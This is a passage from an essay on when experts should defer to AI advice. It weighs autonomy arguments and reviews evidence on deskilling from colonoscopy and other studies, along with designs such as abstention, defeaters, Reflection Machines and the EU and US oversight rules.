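This exception covers more of a novice's decisions than an expert's, because experts can check more. A patient who can't read a scan may defer to software that reads scans very well, but a radiologist who sees spiky edges on a nodule has to take them into account. It is unclear, though, what counts as being able to check. The radiologist can examine the image, but may need a biopsy or months of follow-up to find out whether the system was right. The exception covers a great deal of expert work if checking means finding that out, but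 much less if it means having relevant evidence.

### Choosing to defer

An obvious objection is that people can exercise their autonomy by choosing to defer. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to buy her groceries and choose whatever he wants. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she chose voluntarily and knew what she was agreeing to. Prunkl says the same of delegating tasks to AI. Depending on AI is not in itself a loss of autonomy either, since people already depend on electricity and on one another.

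Raz answers Wolff similarly, arguing that people use their own judgment to recognise a legitimate authority. According to *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024), Raz does not deny the moral importance that Wolff gives to autonomy.

Gur replies that some of the conflict remains even if Raz is right, because one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. A radiologist who decides to follow the software has used her judgment in making that choice, but no longer uses it on each image. This seems correct, but then Wolff cannot condemn the choice merely by appealing to autonomy, because autonomy now counts both for and against it.

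The objection is less effective against Susienka. Sarah delegated a decision about her own dinner, but a judge who delegates a sentencing decision is choosing for the defendant. The judge's free choice to use an AI system doesn't give the defendant the recognition Susienka thinks the judge owes them. Prunkl notes a related problem with a proposal that humans should freely decide what to delegate to AI and be able to reverse that choice. It is unclear whether "humans" means users, operators, citizens or everyone. In breast cancer screening, for example, the hospital, the radiologist and the woman being screened could each make a different choice.

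### Mistakes that others pay for

Professionals usually decide for other people, who suffer if the decision is wrong. In an earlier example, an expert who used their own judgment to override a system with 99% accuracy made more than five times as many mistakes as the system alone. Protecting the expert's autonomy seems a poor justification for the harm to patients.

This objection seriously weakens arguments based only on the expert's autonomy. A radiologist's domain-specific autonomy, or self-government within their area of skill, matters for job satisfaction and professional standing, but it doesn't entitle them to miss cancers that the software would have found. Even Wolff's duty to take responsibility supports the objection, because it includes predicting the results of one's actions, and a responsible radiologist would therefore take the software's better record into account.

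Arguments based on respect for the decision subject are harder to dismiss. Many Kantians say that people may not sacrifice one person's dignity to benefit others. But in medicine, recognition and accuracy both benefit the same patient, so trading some of one for more of the other does not use her as a means to anyone else's ends. In bail decisions, by contrast, a more accurate algorithm might mainly protect the public, while the defendant loses the chance to have a human decide.

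The objection doesn't apply when the radiologist has decisive information that the software lacks, because using their own judgment then also serves the patient.

### Respect and the weight of advice

Another objection is that respect concerns how people should treat one another and has no bearing on the strength of evidence, so the formula for the best weight does not include a person's dignity. If a hospital concludes that its software reads mammograms better than a senior radiologist, it may rate the radiologist's skill lower, but it has not denied that the radiologist is a person.

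This objection seems right about the formula, so the argument from autonomy gives an expert no reason to discount AI advice. A radiologist does not disrespect anyone by giving the software's rating a weight of 0.9 when its record supports that weight.

Still, respect affects parts of the decision that the formula leaves out. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. Susienka describes a bank that designs its credit system to avoid risky borrowers, even though this will exclude some people who would have repaid. The bank is choosing how much weight to give each group's interests, and an accurate prediction can't settle that choice.

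Respecting someone can also require listening to them. A woman who says that the mark on her mammogram is an old scar is offering evidence, so ignoring her would be disrespectful and would probably make the decision worse.

### Preferring the more accurate decision

Some people affected by a decision might prefer AI. A defendant from a group that judges have treated unfairly may trust an algorithm more, and a woman with a family history of breast cancer may want whichever reader misses the fewest cancers. Susienka accepts this and does not want to prevent people from choosing AI judges.

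If a woman wants the more accurate reading, refusing it out of respect for her seems odd. Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss when interfering with someone's choice for their own good is justifiable. The person must face a serious and preventable harm, the interference must be very likely to prevent it, the benefits must outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive method can be available. Forcing a less accurate human reading on her would hardly meet these conditions. The lack of recognition would have to harm her more than the extra risk of a missed cancer, even though she thinks otherwise.

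The best reply is that one person's choice can affect others. Susienka fears that growing use of AI will reduce the incentive to hire and train people to make decisions, so those who want a human decision may be unable to get one. Susienka also suggests that support for AI decision-makers may partly reflect distrust between people. More than half of Europeans polled in 2021 supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. These are good reasons to keep human decisions available, but they give little support for imposing them on people who have chosen AI.

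A preference counts for less if the alternative is bad. A defendant who chooses an AI hearing today over waiting six months in jail for a judge has not shown that they prefer AI. People also cannot choose if they don't know whether AI will be involved, as was the case for the women in the German study.

It makes most sense to treat the right to a human decision as one that people may give up. Whether a human decides would then depend on the wishes of the person the decision is about, not on the professional's expertise. A novice doctor and a leading specialist would have the same duty to provide a human decision to a patient who wanted one.

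### Advice, deference and full delegation

Different versions of the argument from autonomy rule out very different things. The table shows how each applies when a person considers AI advice, defers to it, or lets an AI system decide without anyone looking at the case.

| | Considering advice | Deferring to advice | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff | Allowed | Gives up autonomy, but can be reasonable in technical matters | Gives up autonomy, and the person remains responsible |
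| Susienka | Allowed | Wrong in grave decisions if the person only passes on the result | Wrong in at least some grave decisions, though it may be the best option available |
| Jovchevski and colleagues | Allowed | Wrong in grave decisions if the person has seen evidence against the advice; acceptable if the system is reliably much better and people cannot check | Not acceptable for life-and-death decisions |

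None of them forbids AI advice, no matter how good it is or how often people follow it. An unconditional ban on deference would be hard to defend, because Wolff makes exceptions that would cover many ordinary cases, as do Jovchevski and colleagues. It would also prevent patients from relying on their doctors.

Respect for autonomy has the most force when people delegate a decision entirely to AI, but even then the answer depends on the decision. For example, Eisemann and colleagues calculate that radiologists in German cancer screening could leave images tagged as "normal" unread and still find more cancers than without AI. Clearing an image is a life-and-death decision for the few women who have cancer, so Jovchevski and colleagues' rule against full delegation seems to forbid leaving it to AI. Yet if the software became reliably much better than radiologists, their exception to the rule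 might make human intervention undesirable. They do not explain whether the rule or the exception should take precedence.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the software clear these images if the hospital tells women beforehand and has a person read the images of any who ask. A doctor should still tell a woman that she has cancer and discuss her treatment, because she may need someone who understands what the diagnosis means for her life.

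Hospitals can sometimes instead keep a radiologist in the process but allow only a few seconds per image. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a mistake morally worse when a person makes it by deferring to the AI against the evidence than when a fully autonomous system makes it, because the person was there to exercise judgment. The radiologist would have no real chance to do that in a few seconds. The hospital would be offering women a human decision in name only, and it would be more honest to tell them that the software had decided.

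## How long reliance changes an expert's skill and values

According to the argument from experience, experts are justified in relying more on AI advice because they can spot its mistakes. If relying on the advice weakens that ability, it also weakens the justification, and the experts may not notice.

The imaginary expert who caught 60% of the errors made by a 90% accurate system was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the system alone. Suppose that after some years they catch only 40% of the errors and nothing else changes. Their accuracy falls to 89.5%, so they would now do better by accepting every recommendation. They also follow the advice more often than before (91.5% of the time, up from 89.5%), because they miss more of its errors. Few people would notice a fall of two percentage points in their own accuracy.

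*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, skill grows with practice and decays when a person delegates, and how much they delegate depends on how well delegating has recently worked. People who start with different levels of skill and reliance can therefore end up with very different levels of skill. The model shows that this feedback loop is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether it happens and how fast.

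### Competence and values

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that AI advice can reduce experts' domain-specific autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves within one area of skill. A doctor, for example, could lose autonomy in reading scans and keep it everywhere else. Domain-specific autonomy has two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the field. Authenticity means forming one's own values about the work, such as a view on how much risk of cancer justifies a biopsy.

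Experts' competence suffers when their tools fail without visible signs. People who use a tool well work with it almost without thinking until something goes wrong, then stop and examine it. For example, radiologists can see when a patient stops holding their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because they know the images will be inaccurate. AI systems usually give no such sign. They are less reliable on images unlike their training data, but their ratings of those images look like any others and can be badly wrong even when the reported confidence is high. A radiologist with the skill to find the mistake may therefore not know to look for it.

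Competence can also decline over the years. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. They also cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. An expert who doubts their own judgment may accept advice even when they notice a mistake in it. But many experts are overconfident, so some loss of confidence could make their reliance more appropriate.

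Unnoticed shifts in values damage authenticity. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. The posts and the opinions people gave afterwards tended to reflect the model's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a new value fits who they are only if they can become aware that their values have changed. A radiologist who gradually and unknowingly adopted the software's threshold for a suspicious image could not make that judgment.

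The evidence that long reliance changes experts' values is weaker. The experiment measured opinions on one topic after one session, so it doesn't show that professionals' values drift over years of work. People also absorb values from teachers and colleagues without noticing, and a doctor's standards aren't inauthentic just because they came from medical school. But a trainee can ask a teacher to defend a standard, while a threshold built into software may never be discussed.

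### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence that experts perform worse without AI after they have worked with it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

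The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. The table compares these results with those of a later Norwegian trial.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days when it was off | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (at least one adenoma found) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
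| Norway, experienced doctors (at least one polyp of 5 mm or more found) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (same measure) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Even with the software on, the Polish doctors did not find adenomas significantly more or less often than before they had it. The software seemed to help only when compared with their unaided work in the same months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such software because using it had made doctors worse at the cases they did without it.

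The study was observational, so something else could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, on a somewhat different mix of patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which could happen if those starting rates were high by chance.

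The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be just as bad for patients at the time, but probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

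The Norwegian trial fits that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The detection rate hardly changed for the six doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but their rate afterwards, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start, so they had apparently neither lost nor gained skill.

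These results don't refute the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software completely, so an effect on their attention could have worn off, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. But doctors may improve for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss.

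The review *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore seems right to treat the loss of clinical skill as a warning signal that needs further testing.

Outside medicine, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that AI helped people without special expertise judge news content, but that they then became worse at spotting fake content on their own. Their ability to recognise real content stayed about the same. The argument from experience depends on the ability to spot what is wrong, and the expert in the opening example loses some of it too, catching fewer errors while handling right answers as well as before.

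People can also learn an AI system's mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images either with help from a biased AI system or without it. Those who had help made more errors, and continued to do so after the researchers took the system away. An expert who has learned a system's errors is less likely to catch them.

Surveys are weaker evidence. Many have found that people who use AI heavily score lower on critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, this doesn't establish that their skills declined. People with weaker skills may simply use AI more.

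### Understanding the work or finishing it

Experts may let their skills fade because using those skills takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues gave 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The researchers classed eight participants as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on their survey answers.

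Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. They had to construct a substitute for this record from other information, such as work patterns. Without human guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the model would appear at least 90% accurate, but the result was circular and meaningless.

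Experts more often broke the task into steps, explored the data and questioned the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and skimmed the result. When later asked how their own models worked, experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, although the novices had completed more of the assignment.

The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the assignment on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood it less well. Two designers completed all of it but scored zero for understanding. One data scientist scored 100% for understanding but had completed only an eighth of the assignment.

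Expertise did little to protect people who didn't use it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts who understood least had left almost everything to the agent. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11, including four experts, built a circular one without noticing.

The sessions lasted about two hours, so the study can't show that anyone lost skill. The time limit probably also exaggerated the trade-off, since job applicants had been given several days for the same assignment. The 20 participants all came from one company and reported their own expertise, so the differences between experts and novices are only suggestive.

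Still, the study shows how experts' skills could fade at work without anyone intending it. A manager can easily see whether a piece of work is finished, but not whether the person who handed it in understands it, so an expert who takes the time to understand it looks slow. One of the expert data scientists said that they and their colleagues now read summaries at work instead of the code and its output.

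People may also not realise how much they are handing over. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the assignment than they had said beforehand that they normally are, although the task was also less familiar than their usual work.

### People who never acquire the skill

A beginner who relies on AI from the start may never learn to judge its advice. The European Society for Organ Transplantation, in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, calls this "never-skilling". According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is visible because people do worse than they used to, and in principle they can reverse it by practising again. Never-skilling is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with, and there is no earlier skill to restore.

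Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think that many experts will become "orchestrators", who direct AI systems and answer for work they could not have done themselves. They worry about where future orchestrators will come from:

1. People can supervise AI systems responsibly only if they can tell good work from bad.
2. They learn to do this through long practice, which usually begins with simpler tasks in junior jobs.
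3. AI is taking over many of those tasks, so employers may hire fewer beginners.
4. So the technology that makes skilled supervisors necessary may also prevent people from becoming skilled supervisors.

The main example is Maya, an accountant with 15 years' experience in the restaurant business. Her employer gave her three months to build a revenue-analysis system in software she had never used. She built it with code from ChatGPT that she could not have written herself, and checked the results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed, for instance, when the system gave figures for a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. A beginner could have got the same code but might not have noticed the wrong figures.

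Maya's story illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because it is a single anonymised case from a consulting project. Her method is also limited, since she could check the totals but not the code and would probably miss a mistake that left the totals looking right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experts are especially likely to rely on AI too much when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

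The claim about junior jobs is uncertain. Rousse and Scapini cite research suggesting that employers have cut junior hiring in work exposed to AI, but they acknowledge that the cause is disputed.

There is better evidence that people can do a task well with AI without learning it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants attempted data-science tasks. Those with AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at identifying the AI's limitations. They were also more confident in what it could do. People who trust a system more and know less about its weaknesses will tend to check its advice less and miss more errors when they do.

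The long-term effect on doctors in training is still unclear. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials and found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI software. It names their later performance without the software as the research priority. The Norwegian trial suggests little lasting effect either way, but some of its less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies after they stopped using the software.

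Rousse and Scapini propose an apprenticeship in which novices use AI, but only after doing some of the work by hand. They then compare AI output with known examples and try to diagnose what went wrong, and an experienced colleague explains why a particular output is good or bad. A novice accountant would not have to do every reconciliation by hand, and could see far more cases than in a traditional apprenticeship.

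This seems a sensible way to learn, since it provides the quick, clear feedback that many experts lack. However, Rousse and Scapini describe their answer as exploratory, and it doesn't solve a problem of incentives. Training beginners is expensive, and an employer who pays for it may lose them to one who doesn't. Each employer might therefore prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, even if a shortage of trained people would leave all employers worse off.

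### Skills that may safely lapse

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and few people mind. Buijsman and colleagues say that a programmer who becomes less able to code alone may have lost nothing important if they write better code with AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. For example, if software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths.

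The calculation about overrides supports this reply. When the system was 99% accurate, the imaginary expert was less accurate than the system alone, so they would do better if they lost the ability to spot errors and accepted every recommendation.

But this assumes that the system stays 99% accurate. That figure comes from past cases, and the system may do worse when a hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did poorly when independent researchers tested it. It would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Hospitals were already using the model, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

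A skill can therefore lapse safely only if failures can be detected without it. Patients' later health sometimes makes this possible. A large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening will have missed. Counting them doesn't require skill at reading mammograms. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, with no sign that readers with AI were missing more.

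This kind of check is slow and isn't always available. Courts, for example, could not learn from detained defendants' cases that a bail algorithm had become too harsh. People who can still judge such cases well without the algorithm may then be the best protection.

Not every expert has to keep the skill. A hospital might need only some of its radiologists to be able to read scans without AI, enough to check samples of the software's work and take over if it breaks down. They would need regular practice, and the hospital would need to test whether they could still do it well. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI can hide poor results without it.

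An expert whose skill has lapsed can still have an excellent reason to follow AI advice, based on the system's record and any checks that would reveal a failure. This is no longer the reason given in the argument from experience, because a novice with the same information could rely on the record and checks just as well.

The reply also works less well for values than for skills. If the software had gradually shaped how many unnecessary biopsies radiologists would accept to find one more cancer, counting missed cancers would not reveal it. Buijsman and colleagues consider such a change more worrying than a loss of competence, because it is harder to notice and undo.

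## Ways of giving advice that leave the judgment with the expert

The timing of AI advice and the information shown with it can change how experts use the advice. Ideally, they would follow more of the right advice and still override at least as much of the wrong advice.

### Forming an opinion first

The simplest method is to have experts record their own answer before they see the AI system's. Clinicians in the kidney trial did this. They almost never gave up a correct diagnosis, but they often kept a wrong one when GPT-5 was right. Answering first may protect people from bad advice without helping them accept good advice. The trial had no group that saw the suggestions first, so it can't show how much the order mattered. It also found no significant difference by experience.

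Answering before seeing the advice also takes effort. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which making it harder to accept advice without thinking reduced over-reliance but added work. The German screening software limits this work by alerting radiologists only after they have judged the images unsuspicious, when the advice could still change the decision.

A stricter version keeps the expert's opinion separate from the AI system's. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast screening study by Dembrower and colleagues in which one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently. Usually two radiologists do this. A woman had further tests if either reading was suspicious. This saved work and increased the share of cancers found. The radiologist still practises the whole task, which should help prevent deskilling. But if either reading is enough to refer a woman, the radiologist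 has no chance to dismiss the AI system's false alarms.

### Explanations

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested marks that show where the problem is on a chest X-ray. The 222 participants were radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They diagnosed eight cases with advice that was always correct but only sometimes included the marks.

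The marks improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% and radiologists' by 3.41%, but the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that marks help non-experts more, because the two gains are similar and the main analysis did not test the difference between them. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. Perhaps a mark helps anyone who has not yet found the problem, and radiologists have usually found it already.

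Because all the advice was right, anything that made physicians follow it more would have improved their accuracy. The experiment can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would mislead them or help them see that the advice was wrong.

Some of the advice in the used-car experiment was wrong. People who saw written explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, about as often as without explanations (40.0%). Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the system reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. Explanations are probably more useful when people can check them against the case, as the reviewers of default judgments could.

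### Advice split into its sources

Some AI systems combine several kinds of information into one verdict. Mishra and colleagues tested whether it helps to also show a separate verdict for each kind. Half of their participants saw one verdict based on a car's photographs and another based on its specifications, as well as the overall verdict. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, but the participants didn't know this.

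| | Without separate verdicts | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: follows right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: overrides wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: follows right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: overrides wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People took agreement among the separate verdicts as a sign that the advice was right and followed it more, even when it was wrong. Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

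Agreement would be better evidence if the verdicts came from independent sources. Here they all came from the same language model, so they could share its mistakes. The quiz teams made a similar error when a second AI system repeated their wrong answer.

Participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice, but none of them was a professional. A professional appraiser might know which source to believe when the photographs and specifications conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree, and telling people what disagreement means for the system's reliability. This would help only if disagreement predicts mistakes, and the experiment was deliberately designed so that it didn't.

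### AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI system can also abstain from giving advice when it is likely to be wrong. In their personal finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues studied how people react to this. They told one group that the AI system would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it actually abstained on two tasks chosen at random. The other group received advice every time. On the last two tasks, both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

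| | Advice every time | Advice with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% (not a significant difference) |

Abstention seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. When advice came every time, acceptance among those experts whose first answer was wrong fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session, but it did not fall with abstention. The experts also reported less mental effort with abstention, but this explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

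The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were. Their measured accuracy on the tasks made no detectable difference. The advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstention helps experts catch mistakes in it.

Abstaining when unsure could improve decisions in a different way. Suppose a system would be right in 90 of 100 cases if it answered them all, but it abstains in the ten it is least sure of, five of which it would have got wrong. An expert who follows it in the other 90 cases will be right in 85 of them. Following the system in all 100 cases would have given 90 right decisions, so the expert does better only by getting more than five of the remaining ten right. An expert is more likely to manage this than a novice, but cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too.

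Abstention would also make overriding the remaining advice harder to justify. The system would be right 17 times for every mistake, so an expert would have to be more than 17 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, compared with nine times without abstention.

### Pre-filled answers

Software can save experts time by filling in answers for them to correct. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 clinicians, 14 of them medical students. The clinicians had to find every medical term in doctors' notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. This takes expertise because, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

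In the first stage, the clinicians chose the terms themselves, and some saw a list of ten possible concepts for each term. These clinicians used the lists sensibly, searching further only 17% of the time when the right concept was listed but more than 80% of the time when the system could not find it. They did worse when the researchers secretly removed right answers that the system would normally have listed. They searched for 73% of these items and got only 53% right, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups, because they had learned where the tool usually failed and were less prepared for it to fail elsewhere.

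In the second stage, the software filled in the easier answers for most of the clinicians. They corrected most of the software's errors, although ten accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Omissions were a larger problem. Clinicians with pre-filled answers marked a median of 58% of the terms that the software had not filled in, compared with 74% for those who started from a blank page. One clinician went from 63% in the first stage to 37% in the second, yet reported double-checking for missing terms.

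The study found no sign that clinicians who had done better in the first stage were less affected, though it was small enough to miss such a link. Only three clinicians worked without pre-filled answers in the second stage, so the comparison between groups is imprecise. But nearly all the clinicians who had pre-filled answers also marked a smaller share of these terms than they had before.

Clinicians given pre-filled answers still found slightly more terms overall than those without them, because the software supplied so many of the easy ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the harder terms matter. Levy and colleagues suggest that one person do the task without pre-filled answers and a second then use the software's suggestions to add what is missing.

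### Warnings that advice may be wrong

In philosophy, a defeater is information that gives someone a reason to doubt a conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a proposal to build defeaters into AI systems. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to think the system is unreliable in a particular case, such as a warning to a radiologist that an image is unlike those in the system's training data. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different answer, such as blood test results that fit another disease better than the one the system suggests.

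Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It uses records of the medicines a person has bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. If the system showed that a vet wrote the prescription, the doctor would know to discount that purchase.

A warning is useful if it appears much more often with wrong advice than with right advice. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a warning appears with 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. When the warning appears, the system is right only 43% of the time, so the expert should check the advice closely. But if the warning instead appears with 30% of the right answers, the system is right 82% of the time even when there is a warning. An expert who overrode the advice at every warning would then do more harm than good. Jovchevski and colleagues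 acknowledge that frequent warnings could also overload experts or lead them to ignore warnings.

Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence for defeaters is still lacking. Levy and colleagues tested something similar by flagging pre-filled answers as high or low confidence for five of the clinicians. The high-confidence answers were right 90% of the time and the low-confidence answers 70%, but the flags had no noticeable effect on how often the clinicians corrected mistakes. Some of the clinicians said they paid little attention to the flags.

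An undercutting defeater may suit a novice, who can act on it by asking for help, but a rebutting defeater is useful only to someone who can weigh the evidence for two diagnoses.

### Reflection Machines

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second computer system that asks experts questions about their decisions instead of recommending an answer. The expert sees the AI advice and chooses a provisional answer. The Reflection Machine then asks about the weakest evidence for that answer, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a missing test that could change the decision. The expert can then keep or change the answer.

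Their example is a 40-year-old man with chronic back pain. A prediction tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. His pain continued until a physiotherapist suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. A Reflection Machine might have prompted the surgeon to think about the man's leg pain, which came on when he walked and went away when he rested.

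The example shows how a question could help, but Haselager and colleagues chose it knowing how it ended. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and the expert usually follows it, a machine that questions every decision will mostly challenge correct ones. The questions will improve accuracy only if experts change their minds much more readily when they are wrong than when they are right.

Jovchevski and colleagues recognise that a Reflection Machine could ask poor questions, that people may answer mechanically, and that emergencies leave no time for it. They think its mistakes are less dangerous than those of an ordinary AI adviser because it gives no answer to defer to. This is plausible, but a leading question could still push a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis.

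Researchers have built a prototype that can ask such questions about simplified medical and legal cases, but this shows only that the idea is technically possible. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, classify the questions a machine could ask. They discussed the classification with five medical and educational researchers, but this did not test whether the questions improve decisions. Evidence on related methods is mixed. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that phrasing explanations as questions improved people's judgment. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that physicians liked seeing evidence for and against a decision but did not become more accurate.

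Nobody yet knows whether Reflection Machines would help experts more than novices. An expert is more likely to know what a question about leg pain implies, but may also be quicker to dismiss it.

### A second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI

The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a rule for doctors who use an AI system as a second opinion. A doctor may proceed if the system's diagnosis matches their own, but has to consult another doctor if it differs.

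The amount of extra work depends on how often the AI system and the first radiologist disagree. In the earlier example, the AI system is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80% of the time, and they disagree on 260 of 1,000 mammograms, so a second radiologist has to read about a quarter of them. If the second radiologist is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, and the hospital goes with the majority, it will be right on 928 mammograms, compared with 900 for the AI system alone.

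But doctors often find the same cases hard. If the second radiologist sided with the AI system as often as second people did in the data Berger and colleagues analysed, the majority would be right only about 885 times. The hospital would pay for 260 extra readings and get worse results than if the first radiologist had always accepted the AI system's answer.

Under this rule, weaner doctors get more help, and no one has to decide who counts as an expert. With the same AI system, a doctor who was right 60% of the time would need a second opinion in 420 cases, and one who was right 90% of the time would need it in 180. Still, even a leading specialist could not override the system without consulting someone. If the system were right 99% of the time, it would be right in 198 of its 206 disagreements with the first radiologist, so the second doctor would rarely have a mistake by the system to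 correct.

The rule also gives busy doctors a reason to agree with the AI system, because agreeing lets them skip a consultation. The rule would therefore work best if doctors had to record their diagnosis before seeing the advice. Even then, it would not catch the errors on the 20 mammograms that the radiologist and the system both misread.

### European and American rules

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many medical devices and some tools for courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the risk of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training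 and authority. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the software is meant to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly cannot qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the independent review condition remains in the law.

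The American test assumes that professionals who can see the reasons for a recommendation know enough about medicine to judge them. It makes sense to regulate software more strictly if its users cannot check its advice. But professionals who can check advice don't always do so. The clinicians who accepted "persistence" for a cough could have looked up its definition with one click.

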